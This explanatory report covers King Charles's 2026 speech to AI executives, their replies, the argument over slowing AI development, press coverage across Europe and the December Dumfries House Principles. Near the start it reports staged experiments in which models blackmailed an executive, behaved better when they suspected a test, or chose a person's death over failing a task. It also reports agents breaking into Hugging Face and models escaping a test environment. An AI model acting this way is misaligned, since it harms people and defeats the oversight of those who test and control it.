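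The researchers called the scenario extremely contrived. They had given the models a goal that clashed with the executive's plans, threatened them with replacement and left them few other options. The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction or guessed that it was a test. The researchers checked for this in a related scenario, where the model could blackmail the executive. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This weakens the objection that models misbehave only because they know nothing is at stake. It also supports Coxon's complaint, since a model that behaves better when it notices a test will tend to look safer than it is.

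The experiment shows that 2025 models would sometimes choose a person's death over failing at their task, if someone set up the choice carefully enough. Nobody knows how often such a choice would arise in ordinary use, but it would probably be very rare.

Incidents outside the laboratory have been less violent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed at about the same time that its own models had left a test environment and got into real computer systems, as Fortune reports. Both companies paused some of their testing while they added safeguards. Nobody died, and nothing suggests that the models were trying to hurt anyone. The incidents do show that AI systems will cross real-world boundaries that their makers thought were secure. To kill someone, a system would also have to reach something that can kill, like a hospital network or a laboratory, and have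 a reason to do harm there. The evidence that a system would have such a reason comes mostly from theory and staged experiments.

Of the three meanings, lethal AI in weapons already exists, lethal misuse is plausible and getting easier, and AI that kills of its own accord is the least proven. The last possibility worried Coxon, Hubinger and Marks most.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

A company that warns its product might destroy the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their researchers spoke out, and critics cited by Axios think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations. The critics also suspect that the companies want regulation that would favour them, because they could afford years of compulsory testing that would be too expensive for a start-up. Teknisk Ukeblad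 says the companies may also want to slow their own enormous spending. No company can easily cut back while its rivals keep building, but all of them could if they slowed down together.

The charge doesn't fit Coxon well. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's value. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but he was unlikely to raise its value by accusing the company of gambling with people's lives.

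Hubinger and Marks had not resigned, so this reply does not cover them. What they wrote is a better defence. Saying that your product is dangerously powerful might attract investors, but saying that you have no plan for controlling it invites attention from regulators and lawyers. Axios' reporters also say that they talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Talking to a reporter isn't quite private, but it is unlikely that so many people were faking fear as part of a marketing campaign.

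If motives are a reason to doubt the people who give warnings, they are also a reason to doubt the people who dismiss those warnings. Constantin reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", and the Pentagon wants better AI than China has. Huang opposed a slowdown, and Nvidia earns more when everyone builds AI faster.

Sincere people can still be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was wrongly certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. People who work in the same few buildings and read the same essays can easily share a mistake, so agreement among many insiders is weaker evidence than it looks. Marks's point about seniority has a similar weakness. Senior staff know the most about unreleased models, but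 they have also usually spent the longest among people who hold these beliefs, and they tend to own the most shares.

Critics also complained that Coxon offered no proof. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, screenshots or examples of managers who had ignored a warning sign, and quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News observed that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on anything, because he revealed nothing that the companies had kept secret. This is correct, and Coxon more or less conceded it when he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. That admission is hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company was "acting responsibly".

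But documents of that sort would prove past negligence, and Coxon was mainly predicting how competition would affect careful people. Incidents, experiments and the companies' behaviour under pressure can test that prediction over time, while leaked emails would help only a little.

Altman raised a version of the sceptics' worry about regulation when he told the G7 leaders that the "very real risks" of AI could become the justification for "concentrating power in the hands of the few". He runs one of the few companies that could benefit, which is a reason either to distrust him or to take the remark seriously. A licensing scheme designed around the largest developers could concentrate power even if everyone who asked for it was sincere.

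## What the King asked for and how the companies answered

The King made five general requests, which the table lists in the order AP reported them. He did not ask the companies to accept a licensing scheme or any other particular rule, and he left them to work out what each request would involve.

| Request | How specific | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient means of control before it is all too late" | An ability and a deadline, both undefined | Independent testers confirm that people can stop and correct a system before its developer builds a more capable one |
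| "Fundamental principles" to guide AI | A text, with its contents left open | The companies agree on a text, and outsiders can tell when one of them breaks it |
| AI's benefits "with safety at its heart" | Vague | A company delays or cancels a profitable model because it doubts the model is safe |
| "International cooperation and consensus" | Agreement between countries, with its subject left open | The United States and China, at least, accept the same tests or limits |
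| AI "firmly in the service of humanity, community and the natural world" | The broadest of the five | No single test, but evidence on jobs, on local life and on the energy and water that data centres use would all bear on it |

The request for means of control matters most, because a company could clearly fail to meet it. How much control is "sufficient" depends on the danger. The King made this request straight after speaking of AI in the wrong hands, so he probably meant, at least partly, control over who can use powerful AI and for what. A company would provide that by protecting its models from theft, checking its customers and training the models to refuse dangerous requests. But he also relayed the fear that humanity would lose control of its destiny, and preventing that requires close monitoring of AI systems and a reliable way to shut them down.

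Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, had been much more precise two weeks earlier. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, which reporting rules applied to incidents like July's break-in at Hugging Face. She also asked how confident the government was that developers tested their systems properly before release, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or ministers were considering new legal requirements. She wanted his reply by 18 September, the day after he met the executives at Dumfries House. An evasive reply to these questions would be much easier to recognise than an evasive reply to a request for "sufficient" control.

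A set of principles is easier to deliver, perhaps too easy. Every AI company could sign a statement that AI should benefit people without changing anything it does. To be useful, a principle has to rule out something that at least one signatory would otherwise do. The King's hopes seem to have been modest here. The News International's *King Charles poses as 'neutral convenor' in AI leaders huddle in Scotland* (2026) repeats an unnamed royal source's statement to The Sunday Times that the King wanted to ask, "Would it be helpful to have a set of principles?" The companies and their hosts produced such a text in December.

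Governments had already agreed once to cooperate internationally on AI, at least on paper. Fox News' *King Charles III addresses Bletchley Park AI summit* reported that 28 nations, including China and the United States, signed a declaration at the 2023 summit to cooperate on reducing the risks of the most advanced AI. Since the King was still asking for cooperation nearly three years later, he presumably wanted more than another declaration. The prospects for that were poor. The Next Web reported before the meeting that the United States had been asking the G20, a group of large economies, not to set up any system for governing AI. The European Union already had its own AI law and little interest in adding another set of rules.

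### What the executives said

Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave the fullest reply, in the speech that followed the King's. He said that when a product is not safe enough, companies should "hold it back and keep engineering", and added, "We've always done that". AP reports that he thinks it is up to each company to develop its technology safely and test it properly before releasing it to the public.

Huang's rule is a good one in most engineering. A carmaker that finds a fault in the brakes can prevent harm by delaying the launch. AI systems, however, can do damage before they are released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so holding back the product would not have prevented the break-in. Huang's rule also relies on the company to decide what is safe enough, even though the company loses money by waiting. He endorsed much the same arrangement that Fortune (2026) had called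 "an obvious weakness" in July, when it observed that what controls existed were largely in the hands of the firms developing AI.

His "always" is hard to check because companies rarely announce what they decide not to sell. Some examples support him. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse. But GPT-2 was a research model with no paying customers waiting for it, and it is much harder to hold back a product that rivals are about to match.

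Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI was a few years away, Stan reports. His forecast commits the company to nothing, but it bears on the King's deadline. If he is right and people need good controls before AGI arrives, they have a few years to build them. Huang had said that AGI was already here. The two men probably meant different things by the term, which makes AGI a bad marker for "too late". By Huang's definition, AGI had already arrived without disaster, so anyone who accepted that definition would find the King's urgency a little puzzling.

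Hassabis had also proposed an American-led standards body, which would have answered the King more directly. He recommended it to the G7 leaders in June and made a similar call in July. The Next Web expected him to try out the idea at Dumfries House, since people can test a plan at an informal meeting before anyone has to commit to it. The body could set the same tests for every company, so that no company would decide for itself what "sufficient" meant. It would need the support of the American government, which was resisting new international bodies.

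Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, called for joint work on safety. Stan reports this only in summary, and joint work could mean anything from sharing test results to paying for research together. Her answer differs from Huang's because it implies that companies do safety better together than alone. Cooperation serves each company's own interest, because the public and regulators are unlikely to blame only the company that has a serious accident. A company that invents a good method for catching a misbehaving model therefore benefits more if its rivals use it too. Friar did not go nearly as far as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said he agreed with slowing down. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, so its finance chief was an unlikely person to announce that it would build less.

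Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was grateful to the King for bringing people together "to discuss the role of AI in serving the public good". Koopman published this statement in an article that described the King's speech as upcoming, so it can't be a reply to the speech. The statement doesn't mention safety, control or the pace of development, which is a little strange because Anthropic's chief executive had started the argument about slowing down. Perhaps Anthropic thought a royal invitation was the wrong occasion for that argument. Press reports of the meeting don't quote anything its representative said there.

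According to Stan, the executives did not publicly commit to any changes. They deserve only limited criticism for this, since most had little authority to commit their companies and the meeting was for discussion. But it left the anxious people the King spoke for with very little reassurance that day. Huang's answer could reassure them somewhat if they already trusted the companies to judge their own products, and Friar's could if joint work followed.

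None of the published replies mentions the natural world, a subject the King has cared about for most of his life. The Next Web reports that shortly before the meeting, Huang had called for another 400,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, to come online. Recent GPUs draw roughly a kilowatt each, so 400,000 of them would need about 400 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station, not counting cooling.

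### The argument over slowing down

The background to these answers was the essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published that month after Jacob Coxon's resignation. AP reports that he wrote that the industry might need to slow the pace of its work, while Gioino reports that he argued it should deliberately do so. He proposed, among other things, that companies and countries work out a coordinated plan. According to Koopman, that week's calls for a slowdown were meant to give safety measures time to catch up.

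Some invented numbers show how this is meant to work. Suppose that at the present pace AI will surpass people in three years, and that researchers need five years to find reliable ways of controlling it. The controls then arrive two years late. If the companies halve their pace, AI surpasses people in six years and the controls arrive a year early. This assumes that safety research continues at full speed, which is doubtful because researchers learn a lot about controlling advanced models by studying them, and a slowdown would delay those models too. The gain would therefore probably be smaller, although plenty of safety work remains to be done on existing models.

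The companies have to coordinate because of the competitive pressure Coxon had described. If one company slows down alone, another will produce the dangerous model at nearly the same time. An agreement would help only if each company could check that the others were complying. This may be feasible, since training a leading model takes a huge number of chips in buildings that are difficult to hide. Rivals who agree to hold back their products can also break competition law, so governments would probably have to approve the arrangement or run it.

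Gioino reports that Huang objected to a coordinated pause on the grounds that individual companies are responsible for safety. The best case for his view is that a general slowdown would delay the medical advances the King praised along with whatever is dangerous, whereas a company that holds back one unsafe product delays only that product. A slowdown would also bind only the companies that joined. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the same systems might arrive a little later from developers who had shown less interest in restraint.

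Much of the disagreement is about where the danger arises. If it lies in finished products that testers can examine, Huang's approach provides most of the protection of a slowdown while giving up much less. If it can arise during training and testing, or if models behave well only when they detect a test, then judging each product at the end is too late. The July break-in supports Amodei on this point, but it does not show that a slowdown would work in practice, where Huang's side has the stronger argument. President Trump had dismissed the idea, and a plan without the American government would leave out the country where most of the leading developers are based. Gioino concluded that the split left no clear way to reach the consensus the King had called for.

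The King didn't take a side on whether AI development should slow down. In the passages the press quoted, he doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The royal website carried the whole speech, and reporters had been writing about the slowdown all week, so they are unlikely to have missed an endorsement. He came closest when he said that AI's "substance and its pace" were "both intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". But a person can worry about the pace of AI and want safety work to speed up rather than AI to slow down. The phrase "before it is all too late" is compatible with either remedy. Amodei would have liked the remark about pace, and Huang could credibly say that holding back unsafe products puts safety at the heart of things.

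### Whether the King stayed neutral

By convention, the British monarch stays out of political argument. The King doesn't vote, and he acts on the advice of ministers, who answer to Parliament for it. No court enforces the convention, but it makes sense because the King is unelected, can't be voted out, and has to work with whichever party wins the next election. He can still have opinions, and Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist whose account of the constitution remains the standard one, wrote that the monarch has the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. Bagehot meant in private conversations with ministers, but at Dumfries House the King spoke to companies, and the palace published his remarks.

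The Dumfries House speech was separate from the King's Speech, which the monarch reads out at the State Opening of Parliament. Despite its name, ministers write the King's Speech, and it sets out the laws they plan to pass. *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) uses the phrases "My Government will" and "My Ministers will" near the start, which show that the plans are the government's. The King would read out a bill in the same voice whether he liked it or not, so the text is not evidence of what he thinks. At Dumfries House he had no government programme to read out, and he used phrases like "if I may say so", which would be out of place in the King's Speech.

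The government announced no AI bill at the State Opening of Parliament on 13 May 2026. In *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026), the privacy professionals' association IAPP lists planned laws on subjects including cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition, and calls the lack of a separate AI bill notable. Ministers under Keir Starmer chose to leave it out. The omission does not show that the King thought no law was needed, and his September remarks should not be read as a complaint about it. It is also a poor guide to what ministers wanted by the end of the year, because Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as Prime Minister by December, when *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (McElroy, 2026) was published.

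Members of Parliament can openly press for a law, as Onwurah did, and can make companies uncomfortable in ways a royal host can't. Five days after the Dumfries House meeting, Koopman (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* that Parliament had summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing on AI safety.

The palace had promised more than the convention requires. The Royal official who said the King would not give his own views also told Politico that the King wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate", The Next Web reports. The Sunday Times's source said the King hoped to provide "a neutral space", as he had on the environment and water scarcity. The phrase "neutral convenor" comes from The News International's headline, but it fairly summarises both accounts.

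If that promise is taken literally, the King did not keep it. The "urgency" he saw in considering existential dangers was his own opinion. He phrased "Surely, then, we need sufficient means of control" as a question, but his answer was clear. Some people in the industry and in the American government think that talk of existential danger is badly exaggerated, and the King spoke as if it was not. According to the anonymous briefing, he also felt that agreeing on principles would be hard but that people should still try.

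He had also pressed the point before, which shows that he was a host with a view of his own. In the BBC's *King handed Nvidia boss a letter warning of AI dangers*, Huang recalls that the King handed him the copy of the Bletchley address and said "there's something I want to talk to you about".

The case for the King is that he took no position on anything the guests would have to decide. His speech did not say whether he wanted a new law, a treaty, a slowdown or better engineering. In the fuller version that O'Sullivan quotes, he opened his remarks about AI's development with "we might readily agree", which presented them as common ground. Almost nobody favours insufficient control. He wasn't at odds with the government either. IBTimes UK's *King Charles Meets AI Leaders, Saying Humanity Is 'Anxiously' Seeking Reassurance* (2026) reports that ministers were pushing for stronger safeguards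 at the time. As host, he also had to say something about why the problem was worth discussing.

This defence works for the convention but not for the official's assurance that the King would not give his own views. The convention is mainly meant to keep the monarch out of party disputes and out of decisions that belong to ministers and Parliament, and the King did stay out of them. But he gave a few of his own views, so it would have been more accurate for the official to say that he would not offer his own solutions.

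Neutral wording can also carry a message. A few days before Scotland's independence referendum in 2014, Elizabeth II told a well-wisher outside church that she hoped people would "think very carefully about the future". She named no side, but many people heard support for the union. David Cameron, then Prime Minister, later admitted that he had hoped for something like a raised eyebrow from her. The King was considerably more open about what worried him, but his remarks don't seem to have caused a constitutional row. The most likely reason is that no British party was campaigning for less control over AI. If one had been, the same remarks would have sounded much more partisan.

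## How outlets across Europe reported the remarks

Most people learned of the speech from news reports. These usually carried a few of the King's sentences, after the palace, a news agency, sometimes a translator, and an editor had each decided what to keep. Most of the changes were small, but several altered who was described as afraid, or what they were afraid of.

### From the palace to the headline

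The earliest reports appeared before the King spoke. On 8 September The Next Web relayed Politico's news of the planned meeting. On 14 September, three days before the speech, Agence France-Presse (AFP), the main French news agency, previewed the event for its clients, including Noovo Info, a French-language site in Canada. Noovo Info's *Craintes sur l'IA* (2026) linked the event to fear by opening its headline with "fears about AI", although according to the summary below it, the meeting was to explore how AI could benefit society.

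Extracts from the speech reached the press on the morning of 17 September. *IA, Re Carlo III incontra oggi i vertici delle big tech* (2026), a preview by the Italian news agency LaPresse, appeared at 9:06 a.m. British time and credits Politico. AP followed at 10:45 with "excerpts released in advance", and Stanciuc at 11:35 with lines from Reuters and the magazine Hello!. All three quote the King calling AI's development "deeply concerning" and mention the reassurance he wanted. AP and LaPresse don't mention AI taking life, the wrong hands or means of control. The palace probably kept those lines back for the speech, since they were in headlines within hours, though the reporters may have passed over them.

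The sentence about destiny also changed between the extracts and the final text. AP's version refers to people who "value our humanity", while the published speech, as Stan quotes it, has "value deeply our humanity". AP's version also ends at "destiny", without the reference to souls. A reporter short of space might cut the end of a quotation, but would not normally drop a word from the middle. The palace had probably sent out an earlier draft, or the King added to the sentence as he spoke, so the morning's reporters were not at fault for omitting the reference to souls.

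dpa-AFX, the financial arm of the German news agency dpa, covered the speech in *König Charles warnt vor Missbrauch von KI-Systemen* (2026; "King Charles warns of misuse of AI systems"), which appeared on the finance site onvista at 12:02 p.m. British time. The report describes an afternoon speech in the past tense and quotes nearly all of the darker passages, so either the King had only just finished speaking or the agency was working from a full text it had received in advance. It cites PA, the British national news agency, for the list of companies present. FinanzNachrichten, another German finance site, ran the report under the same headline and with the same opening lines.

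After the Royal Family published the whole speech online, any newsroom could quote it without relying on a news agency. Stan links to the palace's text and also cites Bloomberg. Kopaleishvili (2026) credits AP and a palace press release in *King Charles Warns Against AI's Looming Implications*, written for The Messenger, an English-language newspaper in Georgia. O'Sullivan, who edits the Scottish technology publication FutureScot, gives no source for his quotations, but he almost certainly had the press release too, because he describes the aims of the meeting in the same words that Kopaleishvili takes from it. The Norwegian report in Teknisk Ukeblad carries the initials of the news agency NTB.

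The origin of some reports is less clear. Euronews' *King Charles urges tech bosses to keep AI under human control* (2026) has a reporter's byline, and the page's code labels it as non-agency copy, but its summary resembles a passage in AP's preview. Both say that Britain matters in AI safety although American and Chinese companies dominate the field. Conti's *Intelligenza artificiale, l'allarme di Re Carlo III* (2026), in the Italian online newspaper Affaritaliani, names no agency. *«Φρένο» στην αλόγιστη χρήση της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης ζητά ο Βασιλιάς Κάρολος* (2026), from the Greek news site iefimerida, has an AP photograph, but its text may have come from elsewhere. Zazoom's *Re Carlo avverte i vertici big tech* (2026) is a less direct account of the speech, because Zazoom, an Italian aggregator, was passing on a headline and summary from the newspaper La Repubblica.

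The time on a web page can be misleading because newsrooms often rewrite a story on the same page. AP's preview opened with the King's plea to keep AI in the service of people and the planet. By the next morning, the AP story on ABC News had "amid safety fears" in its headline and a summary about keeping AI under control. Something similar seems to have happened at the Singapore broadcaster CNA. *King Charles warns AI leaders of 'existential dangers'* (2026) first went online at 9:33 a.m. British time, but its headline probably dates from after the speech, since AP and LaPresse did not have the phrase "existential dangers" that morning and CNA last changed the page shortly before 6 p.m. Over the day, the story's focus shifted largely from service and reassurance to danger and control, most likely because the full text was released.

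All these reports draw on the same speech, and most draw on the same document, so ten reports that agree on a quotation are not ten independent confirmations of what the King said. It is more useful to compare how different editors handled the same material.

### Ten reports compared

For Euronews, La Repubblica and iefimerida, the table covers the headline and summary, which are all that many people read anyway.

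| Country | Outlet | Headline, in English | Danger put first | "Take life" | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, by origin | The Next Web (Stan) | King Charles asks AI chiefs to keep the technology under human control | Loss of control | Yes, as a warning from AI's makers | None in the summary |
| Europe-wide | Euronews | King Charles urges tech bosses to keep AI under human control | Loss of control | Not in headline or summary | None in headline or summary |
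| Germany | onvista (dpa-AFX) | King Charles warns of misuse of AI systems | Misuse | Yes, as a warning from AI's makers | None |
| Norway | Teknisk Ukeblad (NTB) | King Charles asked AI leaders to act to avoid catastrophe | Catastrophe, then loss of control | No | Yes, critics who doubt the companies' motives |
| United Kingdom | FutureScot (O'Sullivan) | King warns of "existential dangers" posed by artificial intelligence | Existential danger from AI | Yes, as a warning from AI's makers | None |
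| Italy | LaPresse | King Charles III meets big tech chiefs today: "Let us not lose control of our destiny" | Loss of control | No | None |
| Italy | Affaritaliani (Conti) | King Charles III's alarm: "Deeply worrying in substance and speed" | The nature and pace of AI | No | None |
| Italy | La Repubblica, through Zazoom | King Charles warns big tech chiefs: don't lose control of AI | Loss of control | Not in headline or summary | None in headline or summary |
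| Greece | iefimerida | King Charles asks for a "brake" on reckless use of AI | Reckless use | Not in headline or summary | None in headline or summary |
| Georgia | The Messenger (Kopaleishvili) | King Charles Warns Against AI's Looming Implications | AI without proper controls | Yes, as a warning from makers with whom the King "sympathized" | Barely: Mark Zuckerberg's "slightly different" stance |

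These ten reports are a small, uneven sample and were not chosen at random. Three are from Italy. The only British source is a Scottish trade publication, with nothing from the BBC or a national newspaper, and there are no French, Spanish or Polish newspapers. A headline mostly reflects the choice of one editor or agency, so the table does not show what Germans or Norwegians think about AI.

Euronews partly fills the gap in languages. Judging by their web addresses, its French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Polish editions all report that the King called on technology leaders to keep AI under human control. The German edition uses *mahnt*, a word between "urges" and "admonishes", and the Hungarian edition says he asked them to keep AI "in human hands". Euronews chose this emphasis once and then translated it, so the editions should not be counted as separate judgements that human control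 was the main point.

### The shortened quotation

The Next Web's headline for shared links kept eight of the 31 words in the King's sentence about destiny, as it appears in the palace's text.

Stan's article has two headlines. In the one at the top of the page, the King "asks" AI chiefs to keep the technology under human control. The other, which is in the page's code for social networks and messaging apps to use when somebody shares the link, is "We will not lose control of our destiny: King Charles to AI chiefs".

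The King did say those eight words, but newspapers usually print a quotation next to a speaker's name to report what the speaker asserts, so the headline reads as a vow or a confident forecast. Suppose the chairman of a troubled bank says that savers want to hear that their money is safe. A newspaper that printed "'Their money is safe': chairman to savers" would quote his words accurately but misreport his meaning, and savers who believed the headline might lose money.

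Stan's article begins with the whole sentence, including the mention of souls, which corrects the impression for anyone who opens it. The line below the main headline also explains that people want reassurance. Someone who only scrolled past the link would have seen the vow. The article's web address has another version, which uses the words "existential dangers". The same report therefore presented the King as promising, asking or warning, depending on where a reader looked.

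Euronews also had two headlines, and the one for sharing was again more forceful. On the page the King "urges" technology bosses to keep AI under human control, while in the shared version he "says AI must be kept under human control". Two cases don't establish a rule, but outlets have an obvious incentive to make the shared headline more forceful, because it competes with everything else on the screen and a flat statement is easier to read than a report of what some people are anxious to hear.

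Italian coverage changed the sentence in a different way. LaPresse's headline has *Non perdiamo il controllo del nostro destino*, "Let us not lose control of our destiny", in quotation marks, which makes the line an appeal by the King that includes himself. Under the headline, however, LaPresse correctly says that the King will ask for reassurance. Conti's subheading, also in quotation marks, is "Let humanity keep control of its own destiny". It replaces "we" with "humanity" and "not lose" with "keep", and omits the person who is to give the reassurance.

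La Repubblica's headline, as Zazoom reproduces it, is *Non perdete il controllo dell'IA*, "Don't lose control of AI". In this version the King orders the executives to keep control of AI, whereas he had spoken of "our destiny". That demand is considerably narrower, because the owners of AI could control it perfectly and still leave everyone else without a say.

Italian editors fairly often put the gist of a remark in quotation marks, and Italian readers may allow for this. The practice still risks distorting a sentence whose meaning depends on who wants what from whom. Other newsrooms preserved that meaning more closely. dpa-AFX translated the whole sentence, including *Zusicherung* (assurance) and the reference to souls. In its headline, IBTimes UK reported the King as saying that humanity was "anxiously" seeking reassurance. This still attributes the wish to people other than the King,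 but it widens the group from those who value humanity to humanity as a whole.

### Whose fear it was

At least four of the ten reports quote the remark that AI might "take life", and all four attribute the warning to the people who make AI, not to the King himself. O'Sullivan's version is the least likely to mislead, because he quotes the whole passage without a break, from the praise of medicine to the question about control. Stan splits the sentence into short quotations but names the technology's creators before mentioning killing.

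The German version is accurate but easier to quote misleadingly. German has a verb form for reported speech, which signals that a claim is someone else's. dpa-AFX uses it for the makers' warning that AI risks developing darker capacities. The next sentence is a direct quotation: "Perhaps even that of taking life", said Charles. Anyone who reads both sentences knows that he was still passing on the makers' warning. An editor who quoted only the second, because it is short and dramatic, would make the King appear to predict that AI will kill, even without misquoting him or intending to deceive.

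Kopaleishvili keeps the quotation and its attribution but introduces them by saying that the King "sympathized" with the developers' stance. This is an interpretation, since the King passed on their warning without endorsing it. It has some support because he spoke of urgency immediately afterward, but that urgency was about AI in the wrong hands.

The NTB report in Teknisk Ukeblad most strongly attributes a fear to the King himself, although it leaves out the words about taking life. It says the King "fears" that AI may come to pose an existential threat, with the Norwegian phrase *eksistensiell trussel* in quotation marks. In the fuller quotation just below, he speaks of existential *dangers*, and of dangers that arise when technologies fall into the wrong hands. The summary therefore attributes the danger to AI itself rather than to the people who might misuse it. The word "fears" is reasonable,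 since the King volunteered his view that the matter was urgent, but what the report says he fears is wrong, or at least much broader than his sentence supports.

NTB's translation also understates the King's concern in one place. He said that there "seems urgency", which NTB translated as *et visst hastverk*, roughly "a certain haste". This makes him sound as if he had noticed people hurrying, when he was telling them to hurry. Norwegian readers would therefore first have seen the King as more frightened of AI than his words justify, and then read a quotation in which he sounded oddly relaxed about it.

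### Misuse, human control or catastrophe

The differences in framing come largely from how each newsroom handled the phrase "existential dangers". The King used it about technologies "falling into the wrong hands". dpa-AFX kept that condition in its opening sentence, which says he warned of existential dangers *beim Missbrauch* (in the misuse) of AI systems. O'Sullivan's headline omits the condition and describes the dangers as "posed by artificial intelligence", although the full quotation lower down includes it.

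That makes dpa-AFX the most faithful to the King's sentence about danger. Its headline is less fair to the speech as a whole, because the makers' warning and the plea about destiny come later in the report, where they look like further consequences of misuse. Someone who read only the headline would have thought the danger was criminals and hostile states, and the solution was to control who can use AI.

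Euronews' headline would have left nearly the opposite impression. The word "human" suggests control over machines, whereas the King's request for "sufficient means of control" was at least partly about users. The headline is a reasonable summary of the sentence about destiny, but it doesn't cover the concern about users, because a weapon that obeys terrorists is under human control.

NTB's headline about averting catastrophe is broad enough to cover both dangers. Its report was also unusual in including critics who think the companies' warnings may serve the companies' own interests. dpa-AFX, O'Sullivan, LaPresse and Conti quoted no critics, though this matters less because their reports were short and the speech was the news. dpa-AFX did cover the disagreement that week, but in separate articles, which onvista linked below the agency's report on the speech. In one, China rejected the American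 companies' warnings about AI, and in another, President Trump declared that he was the only guardrail AI needed.

Reporters who relied on AP's preview would not have found anyone in it who doubted the danger either. It cites Amodei, Altman, Coxon and Louise Haigh, a senior British minister who spoke of "huge risks" without the right guardrails. The critics NTB cites question why the companies give their warnings, which leaves open whether the warnings are true. A Norwegian reader might easily have thought these critics doubted the danger itself.

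The Greek outlet iefimerida used the word "brake" in its headline, an awkward choice that week because Amodei and Altman had just spoken in favour of slowing AI development. A hurried reader could have concluded that the King had joined them. The word referred to the reckless use of AI rather than the speed of its development, but the King had not asked for a slowdown in either.

Some newsrooms also changed the balance between hope and worry. The King called AI's development intriguing and deeply concerning "in equal measure". dpa-AFX and LaPresse both changed "intriguing" to the slightly warmer "fascinating". dpa-AFX kept "in equal measure", while LaPresse put only the worry in bold. Conti quotes both descriptions in the text but only the worry in the headline, and leaves out the King's praise for AI in medicine.

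O'Sullivan's report covered the medicine, the killing, the wrong hands and the plea for control, but left out the sentence about destiny. LaPresse printed that sentence in an altered form and did not mention killing. Teknisk Ukeblad included neither remark, but did report that some people distrust the companies' motives. Stan and dpa-AFX printed both remarks and attributed them to the right people. dpa-AFX did so in only four paragraphs, so lack of space is a weak excuse for the other outlets.

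## The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

The talks that began at Dumfries House led to the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence, a five-page document containing ten voluntary principles. The Ditchley Foundation published it eleven weeks later, on 4 December 2026, and the King hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace that day for the people who had worked on it.

The Ditchley Foundation had developed the wording in confidential discussions over the autumn. It says that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and "other major technology companies" contributed, as did figures from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy. According to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), the King acknowledged that the drafting had involved robust debate and some disagreement. Outsiders don't know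 who disagreed or about what, so it is hard to tell whether a vague sentence is a compromise between two firm positions or all that anybody wanted to say.

### The King's December speech

In September the King had passed on other people's wish to hear that humanity would not lose control of its destiny. At the palace he came closer to saying so himself. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that "the decisions will remain ours" and that the consequences would too. He had just spoken of "obligations on all of us", so he probably meant that people can't hand their responsibility for AI to the machines, although the words alone sound like the reassurance the anxious public had wanted. The claim about responsibility is safer than a forecast of human control, because people would still be responsible for what they had built even if they lost control of it.

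The King was also more impatient than in September, when he had asked for means of control "before it is all too late". He now called the issue of responsible development "even more acute". ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that, now that the principles were written, he wanted their "more rapid and practical implementation" because there was "little time to lose". This put him close to the government's position. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who attended the reception, had warned four days earlier that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" beyond which it could outpace people's ability to control it.

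The King also drew on harmony, an idea he has promoted for decades and set out in a 2010 book of that name. It holds that people are part of nature and that modern society should live in balance with the rest of it. He had already applied the idea to AI in September, when he said innovation belonged "within the wider systems upon which we all depend". A company that took this seriously would judge a new model by the electricity and water its data centre uses, as well as by what the model does.

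In December he applied the idea of harmony to technological progress and human values, which he said were "not opposing forces". This is sometimes true, as when AI helps to find a new drug. But a company that delays a profitable model because it might be unsafe gives up money, and perhaps its lead over a rival. Talk of harmony makes it easy to forget that someone has to bear those losses.

The King's charity gave the environment even more weight. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, says on behalf of the King's Foundation that the principles recognise the importance of "the wisdom of the natural world". The ten headings refer to nature only as "the environment".

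### What the ten principles would require

Thesis9 lists all ten headings. Most of the detail in the middle column comes from Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026). The right of appeal and the warning about data centres come from Thesis9, which credits Politico for its account of the "practical implications" under each heading. The last column is an interpretation, because the principles set no pass-or-fail tests for companies.

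| Principle | Detail | What it would require of a company |
|---|---|---|
| AI is an essential engine of human progress | None | Nothing, since this is a claim about AI's value |
| Prudence at the frontier is common sense | The "frontier" means the most capable AI | Delay or stop work on a leading model while its risks are unclear |
| AI must serve human beings and the environment | None | Turn down profitable uses that harm people or nature |
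| Power carries responsibility and should be accountable | No person, company or country should gain unchecked power through AI | Accept outside checks, and refuse customers who want AI in order to escape theirs |
| Human accountability must hold where the stakes are ultimate | Humans decide whether to kill, convict, or deny care or freedom; people can appeal to a human | Refuse to supply systems that make such decisions alone |
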